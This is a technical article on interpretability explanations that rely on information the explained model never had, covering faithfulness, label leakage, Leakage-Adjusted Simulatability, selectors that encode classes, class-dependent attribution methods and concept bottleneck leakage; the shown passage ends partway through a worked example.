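# Explanations that use information the explained model never had

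## What an explainer may know that the model did not

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced a given output. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces vectors of numbers, and the last layer gives the answer. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. It comes with no description of what it represents, so a second component, the explainer, has to supply one. The explainer may be a statistical method, a small classifier or, increasingly, a language model that writes a paragraph of prose. The model being studied is called the explained model.

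Explainers seldom work from the explained model alone. Developers also give them the correct answers, or captions and medical reports that go with the input, and an explainer that is itself a language model brings knowledge from its own training. Anything the explained model had neither in its input nor in its weights (the numbers it learned in training) is outside information. Outside information can make an explanation more accurate about the world but less accurate about the model, and readers usually cannot tell when this has happened.

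### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If one instead asked people which features they would rely on themselves and presented their answer as the model's explanation, it would be perfectly plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

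Real systems can come close to the second extreme. Jacovi and Goldberg describe text generators that learn from explanations written by humans. Such a generator learns what a good reason sounds like, but its training doesn't guarantee that the reason it gives was the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, might mistake the explanation for the model's reasoning.

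Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers mostly define it through whatever metric they use, and that the metrics often disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating it as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes the idea testable by proposing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The result of such a test depends heavily on which related inputs are used.

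### Where a claim can come from

The flow of information has two stages:

```
input → explained model (its weights) → activations → output
input, activations, output + side information → explainer (its own weights) → explanation
```

Some explainers don't receive every item on the second line, but a single sentence in an explanation can draw on any item the explainer does receive. There are four cases to distinguish.

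Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, built a classifier that predicts which students will fail their final school year, without giving it data on their health. They then asked five language models to explain its predictions to the students. Each language model received the student's profile and the three most influential features according to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. In one condition, the profile included health, with a note that the classifier had not used it. Changing only the health label to "bad" raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's explanations that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. Some told students that poor health "can significantly affect your ability to focus", which is plausible but cannot explain the predictions of a classifier that had no health data. Two of the language models, GPT-4.1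 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not make this mistake.

An explainer may use information in the input that the model did not use. A model can even encode a fact in its activations without relying on it. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and number of words, although the experimenters had designed the task so that neither mattered. An explainer that finds tense in the activations and reports it as a reason for the model's output would be wrong, even though the model did encode tense.

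**Information in the model's weights.** Suppose the input names a person, Alice, and the model learned in training which country she comes from. An explanation that mentions the country goes beyond the input but can still be about the model, although the country may have played no part in the output on a given run. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged when one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. People usually hope to get such information from an explainer with access to activations.

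**The explainer's own knowledge.** A language model that describes activations may also have learned about Alice in training, and may answer from memory. This parametric knowledge, stored in the model's weights, can override the evidence it is given. In another of the datasets that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, on employees in Saudi Arabia, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, and the SHAP values in the prompt showed this. GPT-4o-mini still presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. How often this happens depends heavily on the explainer. Across all datasets, the two smallest language models presented 51–59% of favourable features as reasons for the adverse decision, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

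One response is to have a model explain itself, so that the explainer and the explained model have the same facts in their weights. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning, models explained their own internals better than other models did, including more capable ones. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that a model's better access to its own internals is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Self-explanation also makes the source of a claim harder to establish. The explainer might recall Alice's country from memory or read it from the activations, and because the explained model has the same memory, the answer looks right either way.

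### A test with conditional information

Information theory offers a way to check whether side information has entered an explanation. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a variable $T$ that takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, the entropy is

$$U(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t),$$

in bits. (The usual symbol is $H$, which stands for something else below.) A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a constant has none. The mutual information between $T$ and another variable $R$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$:

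$$I(T;R) = U(T) - U(T \mid R).$$

The mutual information $I(E;S)$ is zero exactly when $E$ and $S$ are independent. The conditional version, $I(E;S \mid H)$, measures how much $S$ reveals about $E$ to someone who already has $H$.

Now let $H$ be the record of the model's run (its input, activations and output), $S$ the side information and $E$ the explanation. An explainer that receives only $H$ computes $E$ from $H$, perhaps with some random sampling that has no connection to $S$. Once $H$ is fixed, $S$ cannot shift the explanation, so $p(e \mid h,s) = p(e \mid h)$ and therefore

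$$I(E;S \mid H) = 0.$$

A positive value means that $S$ has influenced the explanation by some route other than the model's run. To test for this in practice, one holds the run fixed, changes the side information and checks whether the explanation changes. The health experiment did this by changing the label, which the classifier never received, so its run stayed the same. If the two labels are equally likely, mention rates of 2% and 44% imply that the explanation shares at least 0.21 bits with the label, out of a possible 1. An explainer without access to the label would share 0 bits.

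So a failure of this test is informative. A pass shows much less, because an explainer can satisfy the equation by paraphrasing the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. The proof needs one mild assumption, that different sentences never produce identical activations. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If $f$ is the map from a sentence $X$ to its activations, and $f$ has an inverse, then

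$$I(T;X) \ge I(T;f(X)) \ge I(T;f^{-1}(f(X))) = I(T;X),$$

and all the terms must be equal.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a matching property for the standard architecture of current language models. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different activations at the last position, and ordinary training preserves this. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying candidate words at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. Withholding the input text from an explainer therefore does not prevent it from describing the input.

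The test also misses fixed knowledge in the explainer's weights, because the weights are the same on every run and a constant shares no information with anything. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) studies an explainer that is first trained on activations paired with text summaries, then rewarded when another network can rebuild the activation from its text. In use, it receives an activation and no side information, so it passes the test regardless of what it learned from the summaries.

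### The explanation must follow the computation

The equation does not link the explanation to the way the model works, so a second requirement is that the explanation should change when the model's computation changes. To test this, one can substitute a model that reaches its output on different grounds while keeping the input and the side information the same. If the explainer still produces the same text, the text was not about the model.

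A crude version of this check replaces the weights with random numbers. Many methods do badly on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "responsive" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. The paper collects similar results for neural networks. In its own demonstration, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. It recommends also running every method on a randomised network and comparing the findings, though it calls this a low bar.

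Researchers disagree about which changes ought to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations rely on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this, pointing out that different algorithms can sort a list in different ways and return the same result. They seem right, because if faithfulness concerns how a model reached its output, two models with the same predictions can need different explanations.

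An explanation must be sensitive to the model it explains, but sensitivity alone is not enough. For example, a checksum of the weights would change with every model without explaining how any of them work. The explanation has to change when the part of the computation it describes changes. Showing this requires intervening on the model, such as by replacing one activation with another and measuring the effect.

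### An invented X-ray classifier

The following example is made up, to keep the arithmetic simple. A classifier scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. Its score is

$$0.1 + 0.7 \times (\text{hospital marker present}),$$

where the marker is a small tag that one hospital leaves in the corner of its images. The classifier ignores lung opacity, the pale patch a radiologist would look for. The marker appears in 90% of images with opacity and in 10% of those without, and half of all images show opacity. The explainer receives the radiologist's report and writes "opacity" or "no opacity" accordingly.

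| Opacity | Marker | Share of images | Score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | 0.8 | "opacity" |
| yes | no | 5% | 0.1 | "opacity" |
| no | yes | 5% | 0.8 | "no opacity" |
| no | no | 45% | 0.1 | "no opacity" |

The explanation is good for predicting the model's scores but bad for predicting how edits to an image would change them. Images with opacity have a mean score of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and images without it 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17, a difference of 0.56. Someone who sees only the explanation and guesses whether the score is high or low will be right 90% of the time. But removing the opacity and leaving the marker in place does not change the score, while removing the marker lowers it by 0.7.

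The result of the information test depends on what the record $H$ contains. If $H$ includes the image, it already includes opacity, so the report adds nothing and $I(E;S \mid H) = 0$. The explainer then passes even though it copied its answer from the report. If $H$ contains only what the classifier used (the marker and the score), $I(E;S \mid H)$ is 0.47 bits and the explainer fails. The second requirement does not depend on the choice of $H$. If the classifier is replaced with one that scores 0.1 + 0.7 × (opacity present), and the images and reports stay the same, the explainer prints the same words for both classifiers.

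*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports something close to this in real data. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the hospital. These results don't show that a pneumonia network ignored the lungs altogether, as the invented one does.

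### When outside information is legitimate

The same study shows a good use of outside information. Zech and colleagues used the hospital labels to form the hypothesis that networks were exploiting the difference in pneumonia rates. They then tested it by training networks on sets of equal size that differed in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training images. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but was 0.641 on the Indiana images. This evidence comes from the retrained networks, so its strength doesn't depend on where the hypothesis came from.

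Outside knowledge can also help name something that researchers have found without it. Heat maps of the hospital-identifying network highlighted a corner of the image, where someone familiar with radiology was needed to recognise a technician's token. Such a name is harmless as long as it implies no more than the finding supports, but this is hard to ensure when a model's internal scores are labelled in human terms.

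Sometimes people explain a model to learn about what it predicts rather than about the model itself. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP. Both have to fill in values for features they treat as unknown. One fills them in without regard to the known features, and gives no credit to a feature the model ignores. The other uses values that tend to accompany the known ones in the data, so an ignored feature can get credit if it correlates with one the model uses. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. A bank that must tell an applicant why its model refused a loan needs the first method. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease may prefer the second, because a gene the model ignores can still matter to the disease.

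## Explainers that are shown the label

Perhaps the simplest outside information an explainer can receive is the correct answer. Developers often train or prompt explainers with a label, which may be the explained model's prediction or the true label. The prediction is the model's own output, but the true label is outside information because it comes from human annotators and the model doesn't see it when it answers.

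The true label and the model's answer are the same whenever the model is right, so the distinction is easy to miss. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained T5, an early language model, on multiple-choice questions about common sense, and it answered 69% of them correctly. On the other 31%, an explainer with access to the true labels would have explained an answer the model did not give. BLEU, a popular metric, measures how many phrases an explanation shares with one written by a person. People write in support of the true label, so when the model is wrong, an explanation of the correct answer tends to score higher than an explanation of the model's answer.

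An explainer that uses only the predicted label brings in no side information, so it passes the test with conditional information. It can still make up reasons for that label.

### Reasons written for a given answer

Hase and colleagues distinguish two ways of generating an explanation $e$. A reasoning explainer works from the input alone, $p(e \mid x)$. A rationalizing explainer also receives an answer, $p(e \mid x, y)$, so it can start from the conclusion.

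This is easiest to see in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that human explanations of the form "A is a B" usually accompany the label "entailment", while those of the form "A is not a B" usually accompany "contradiction". An explainer trained on such examples can choose the sentence pattern from the label and fill in the nouns from the input, without using any information about the explained model's computation.

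Newer language models can justify almost any label without special training. *EVADE* (2025) asked several of them to explain each of the three possible labels for a pair of sentences, and let them abstain if a label could not reasonably be justified. The models still tended to explain every label. A fluent explanation of a classifier's label is therefore weak evidence about the classifier's reasons, because the explainer would probably have explained the other two labels just as fluently.

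Something similar may happen when a model explains itself. For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six language models match texts to authors of different ages, then revealed the correct answers and asked each model to explain its reasoning. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up for an error. The wording varied by model. Claude Fable 5 mentioned stereotyping in 18 of 96 explanations and GPT-4o in 2 of 114, while DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of 114 by thanking the user, which no other model did. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgment. But counts of phrases can't show that any given explanation was false, because they don't measure what the models relied on.

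People have the same weakness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. The paper accepts that a good rationale can be useful, for example to suggest hypotheses, but denies that it identifies the source of a decision.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations that a model wrote after its answer with reasoning that it wrote before. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The judge always saw the model's first answer, so an explanation that only repeated it did not help. Explanations written afterwards raised the share of exactly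 correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while reasoning written beforehand raised it by 18 to 24. Even a fixed template naming the sentence that had most influenced the answer, as measured by altering the input, raised it by 10 to 17 points.

Llama's earlier reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama and 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that helps predict any model, such as whether the passage contains an answer at all, so the gain alone isn't good evidence that the reasoning describes how Llama works.

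### Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability

An explanation can help an observer predict the model's output in two ways. It can supply reasons that point to the output, or it can simply give the output away, which is called label leakage. Hase and colleagues devised Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS) to separate the two. The observer, or simulator, is a second model trained to predict the explained model's output. For an input $x_i$, an output $\hat y_i$ and an explanation $\hat e_i$, the simulator makes three attempts:

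- $a_i = 1$ if it predicts $\hat y_i$ correctly from the input and the explanation together, and 0 otherwise;
- $b_i = 1$ if it does so from the input alone;
- $k_i = 1$ if it does so from the explanation alone, in which case the item counts as leaking.

The gain on one item is $a_i - b_i$, which is −1, 0 or 1. LAS averages the gain separately over the $n_1$ leaking and the $n_0$ non-leaking items, then gives the two averages equal weight:

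$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}(a_i-b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1).$$

The target throughout is the predicted label, so an explanation of the true label gets no credit for items the model got wrong, unless it happens to help the simulator predict the model's wrong answer.

Suppose there are 100 items, with these invented results:

| Items | Number | Accuracy with explanation | Accuracy without | Gain |
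|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

The plain average gain is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.19, which suggests that the explainer is useful. The adjusted score is (0.25 − 0.05)/2 = 0.10. When the explanations did not reveal the answer, the simulator made one fewer correct prediction out of every twenty with them than without them.

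The equal weighting also makes the score noisy. In this example, one non-leaking item changes LAS by 1/(2 × 20) = 0.025, four times as much as one leaking item. Real data can be much more lopsided. By the simulator's estimate, about 85% of human explanations leak the label for the commonsense questions (CQA), and about 97% do for SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Half of the SNLI score for human explanations therefore comes from roughly 3% of the items. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious.

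They compared human explanations with four explainers built on T5. Two were "joint" models, which learned to answer and to explain side by side. The other two included the explanation in the input to the classifier that chose the answer. Each design had one version that explained from the input alone and one that was also shown an answer. The scores below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

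| Explanations | Shown an answer? | SNLI: simulator accuracy | SNLI: LAS | CQA: simulator accuracy | CQA: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 98.4 | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Joint | no | 93.7 | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| Joint | yes | 100.0 | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Input to classifier | no | 93.9 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Input to classifier | yes | 99.8 | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

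On the commonsense questions, the joint explainer that saw the answer gave the simulator its highest accuracy, 92.3%, but its adjusted score, LAS, was slightly below zero. Both designs still scored higher when they were shown an answer. I would not read this as evidence that rationalizing explainers are more faithful, because LAS measures how much an explanation helps a simulator, not where the explanation came from.

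The scores also change substantially with the random seed and the choice of simulator. With two other seeds, the worst score in the table, −15.8, became −5.6 and −4.7. With RoBERTa, a different language model, as the simulator, human explanations on SNLI scored −1.1 instead of 4.3.

Human raters do not correct for leakage either. Hase and colleagues collected 902 crowdsourced ratings on a five-point scale, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone. The effect was small (3.21 against 3.02 on SNLI), but LAS did not predict the ratings.

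### Codes that survive the adjustment

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, doubted that averaging over two groups solves the problem. An explainer could highlight the first word of a text if the output is 0 and the second word if it is 1, so that the highlight encodes the output and nothing else. If the highlight leaks the output on every item, then $n_0 = 0$ and LAS is undefined. If it leaks the output on all items but one, they argue, LAS is high.

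The arithmetic mostly supports them. Suppose the code leaks on 99 of 100 items, and on those items the simulator is right 70% of the time without the code and always right with it. Then $\text{LAS}_1 = 0.30$. If the code makes no difference on the remaining item, $\text{LAS}_0 = 0$ and LAS is 0.15, which beats the 0.10 of the explainer in the worked example. If the code does make a difference on that item, LAS is 0.65 when it corrects the simulator's answer and −0.35 when it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

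The adjustment limits how much weight the leaking items get but doesn't remove the leak from their gain. Within the leaking group, the simulator can get the answer from the explanation, and it loses that answer when the explanation is removed. $\text{LAS}_1$ still counts the resulting difference in accuracy as a benefit of the explanation.

Sia and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment. They trained explainers for a version of natural language inference in which an image replaces one of the sentences, and deliberately withheld some of the inputs. An explainer that received only the label scored 0.068 on LAS, while one that received the label, the sentence and the image scored 0.047. An explainer without access to the input cannot produce an explanation specific to that input, so a metric that ranks it first is measuring something other than reasons. The difference is small and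 comes from one set-up, but the label-only explainer should have scored lower.

Pruthi and colleagues proposed showing a student model the explanations only while it learns to imitate the explained model. The student then has to predict that model's outputs for new inputs without them. On film reviews, a student based on BERT matched the explained model 91.5% of the time when trained without explanations, 82.8% when trained with a trivial code and 93.9% when trained with highlights based on the model's attention weights. A trivial code can still raise agreement under this method. It did so for one small recurrent network, from 71.1% to 77.4%, but highlighting random words raised agreement to 75.8%, so most of that gain had little to do with the code.

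Explanations that leak the label can still easily outscore other explanations in tests with more recent language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied an evaluation in which a language model has to predict a classifier's outputs after reading explanations of it. Such a simulator can often guess the output by doing the task itself, so earlier researchers had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues added a baseline "explanation" that gives the real class name. Once the simulator is told that Class_0 goes with the concept "surgeon", it can classify the biographies on its own.

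This baseline contains no information about how the classifier works, but with anonymous labels it outscored every other concept-based method they tested. Banning class names from explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym or description can reveal the same mapping. They recommend always including such a baseline to check that a method does better than simply revealing the label mapping. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

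### Selectors that encode the class

An explainer can also learn to leak a label that nobody gives it at the time of use. Some methods explain a prediction by selecting a few features of the input, such as pixels or words. A network called the selector sees the whole input $x$ and outputs a mask $s$, with $s_j = 1$ for each feature $j$ it keeps. A second network, the predictor, sees only the masked input $m(x,s)$ and has to produce the label $y$. Developers train the two together to maximise

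$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big],$$

where $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of features kept. The label can be the true one, if the aim is to explain the data, or the output of a trained model. The hope is that the predictor can succeed only if the selected features are the important ones.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that this hope is mistaken. Its lemma shows that when the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features ($K \le D$), the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per input. The selector can classify the input itself and signal the class through its choice of feature. Keeping at most one of $D$ features allows $D+1$ different masks, which is enough to give each class its own. The predictor learns which class each mask stands for and is always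 right, which maximizes the first term of the objective. A selection that showed the predictor real evidence could not do better on that term, and would incur a larger penalty if the evidence took several features.

If the corner pixels are black in every image of a cat or dog, the selector can keep the top-left pixel for every cat and the top-right pixel for every dog, and hide everything else with a special value. The visible pixel is always black, but its position identifies the class, so the predictor scores 100%. A user would see a single highlighted corner and might conclude that it distinguished the cat from the dog.

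Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator, EVAL-X, to detect such codes. It learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. Each feature is kept or hidden at random with equal probability, so the mask's pattern carries no information about the class. Given one black corner pixel, EVAL-X could do no better than chance at telling cat from dog. Retraining an evaluator on the selector's own masks would not work, because it could learn the code too.

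They tested several selectors on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A network that saw the whole image reached 97.8%.

| Selector | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

In the clearest case, L2X's predictor could identify nearly every digit from one pixel, whereas EVAL-X, given the same pixel, did barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Such a gap doesn't always mean that the chosen pixels encode the digit. INVASE also had one, but it appears to have trained badly and kept much the same pixels for all digits. REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks to prevent such encoding, lost much less accuracy under EVAL-X.

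The same thing happened with chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart. L2X's predictor reached 75.0% accuracy and EVAL-X 54.0%, where guessing gives about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 images and put L2X last on average and REAL-X first. They judged which selections would let a doctor make the diagnosis, so their ranking is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

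Joint training can also leave an important feature out of an explanation. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan may best predict a patient's risk of dying if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may if it is normal. A selector can keep the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest, so the choice of input reveals whether troponin is abnormal even though the predictor never receives its value. In synthetic datasets where one feature played this role for every item, L2X kept that feature in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X always kept it.

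Later work suggests the problem persists. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that joint training can create a false association even when the dataset has none. For instance, commas may be equally common in good and bad reviews, but if the selector picks them more often from good ones, a comma becomes evidence of a good review in the text the predictor sees. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that selectors built on pretrained language models often choose many meaningless tokens (words or fragments of words).

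EVAL-X also misses some explanations that depend on the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations from words statistically typical of each label a model predicted, using no other information from the model. With ten tokens per film review, EVAL-X reached 83.7%, above the level at which it would have flagged a code. EVAL-X can detect a black pixel that stands for "cat" because the pixel is not evidence of a cat, but this means it cannot detect real evidence selected to suit the label.

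### Attributions computed for a chosen class

Several of the most widely used explanation methods pick evidence in roughly this way. SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and Grad-CAM (which draws heat maps for image networks) all score features for one class at a time. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call such methods class-dependent and show that they can make the chosen class look more likely than it is.

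In an invented example, four phrases in a hospital discharge note contribute +2, +1, −1.5 and −1.3 to the log-odds that the patient will be readmitted, and a missing phrase contributes nothing. The total is 0.2, so the predicted probability of readmission is 55%. An explanation for "readmitted" that keeps only the two positive phrases has a total of 3, which raises that probability to 95%. An explanation for "not readmitted" keeps only the two negative phrases and has a total of −2.8, which gives "not readmitted" a probability of 94%. The model's original prediction was close to 50%, but each explanation makes its own class look almost certain.

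If developers choose the class by the true label, the explanation reveals what actually happened to the patient. Jethani and colleagues prove that the top features can then predict the label better than the whole input does:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}(x,y)})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

for some data and some class-dependent method, where $F$ is the true distribution of labels and $x_{\text{top}(x,y)}$ are the features that score highest for class $y$. Removing parts of the input cannot add information about the label, so the surplus must come from the choice of features.

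Using the predicted label prevents this. The prediction is a function of the input, so the explanation is too, and a second lemma shows that no such explanation can beat the full input on average. The explanation can still exaggerate in individual cases, as in the step from 55% to 95%. A doctor who only has time to read the highlighted phrases would miss the opposing evidence.

As an alternative, they propose scoring features by how well they preserve the model's whole distribution over classes. Their method SHAP-KL gives a subset of features $s$ the value

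$$v_x(s) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_s)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. It then divides the credit among the features with Shapley values, as SHAP does. By this standard the best pair of phrases in the example is +2 and −1.5, which gives 62%, the closest that any two phrases come to 55%.

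The evaluation covered heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. An evaluator trained on random masks predicted the true label from each method's top few per cent of features, then from progressively more. On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods scored higher with a fraction of the features than with all of them when they used the true label. SHAP-KL and a faster variant generally did not, though each scored slightly above the full-input result on one dataset. The lemma rules out a real gain for these two methods, so their small excesses indicate the size of the evaluator's error. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input result by more than that, so leakage is the likelier cause.

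With the predicted label, the results are mixed. The scores below are average log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| Fast variant of SHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |

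The new methods clearly outperform SHAP and LIME on heart recordings, and the fast variant also clearly outperforms them on retinal photographs. SHAP and LIME do slightly better on discharge notes. Jethani and colleagues therefore recommend methods like theirs when the true label is used, but make no general recommendation when the predicted label is used. The score also measures how well the selected features predict the true label, so a method could score well by finding features that are relevant to the disease but don't affect the model's prediction.

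Class-dependent methods remain useful when the question is about one class. For example, a chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule make a model predict that it will stop bacteria from growing. If the chemist computes attributions for that class on every molecule, the choice of class reveals nothing about any of them.

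## Concept leakage: scores that carry more than their names say

Attribution methods try to explain a model after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model has the explanation built in. It first predicts concepts that people have chosen and named, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour", and then predicts the label from those concept predictions alone. The concept scores serve as the explanation, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful, even though every label prediction passes through them.

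Explanations based on concept scores are faithful only if each score measures what its name describes. Concept leakage occurs when a score carries information about the label or other concepts beyond what the named concept contains. The prediction can then depend on information that the list of concepts doesn't show. The model computes the scores from its input, so they pass the test with conditional information. The names come from outside the model, because human annotators supplied them, and a name may not cover everything in its score.

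Leakage also matters when someone fits a bottleneck to explain another model. Suppose a bottleneck trained to imitate a classifier agrees with it on 95% of inputs. If the scores leak, the leaked information could have produced that agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that the named concepts are enough to reproduce the classifier's behaviour, let alone that the classifier uses them.

### Three training schemes

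Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the version that most later work builds on. Each training example has an input $x$, its true concept values $c$ and a label $y$. A concept predictor $g$ turns the input into one score per concept, $\hat c = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a prediction, $f(\hat c)$. There are three ways to train them:

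- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the true concepts, and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts. Only at test time does $f$ receive the scores from $g$.
- In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x_i),\,c_i\big) \Big],$$

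where $L_Y$ and $L_C$ measure the errors on the label and on the concepts. With $\lambda = 0$ this is an ordinary network, and a larger $\lambda$ holds the scores closer to the true concepts.

Independent training doesn't train $f$ on the scores, so $f$ can't learn to use any extra information in them. Sequential training lets $f$ learn to use whatever extra information the scores happen to contain. Joint training also rewards $g$ for putting such information there.

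Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. The independent model misclassified 24.0% of the birds, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. They note that the joint model may change the concepts to improve its label predictions. Its concept error was 3.1%, against 3.4% for the independent model, so concept accuracy would not reveal such a change.

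A person can intervene on these models, which is one of their attractions. If a radiologist sees that an apparent bone spur is an artefact, she can set that score to zero, and $f$ recomputes the diagnosis. Such corrections are also useful for detecting leakage.

### Room for the label in a soft score

Most concept bottleneck models use soft scores, which can take any value in a range, for concepts that are simply present or absent. An invented example shows why this leaves room for leakage. Two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are independent and each is true half the time. The label is $y = c_1 \text{ OR } c_2$, so it is 1 if at least one of them is true. A model gives $c_1$ the following scores:

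| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $y$ | Score for $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

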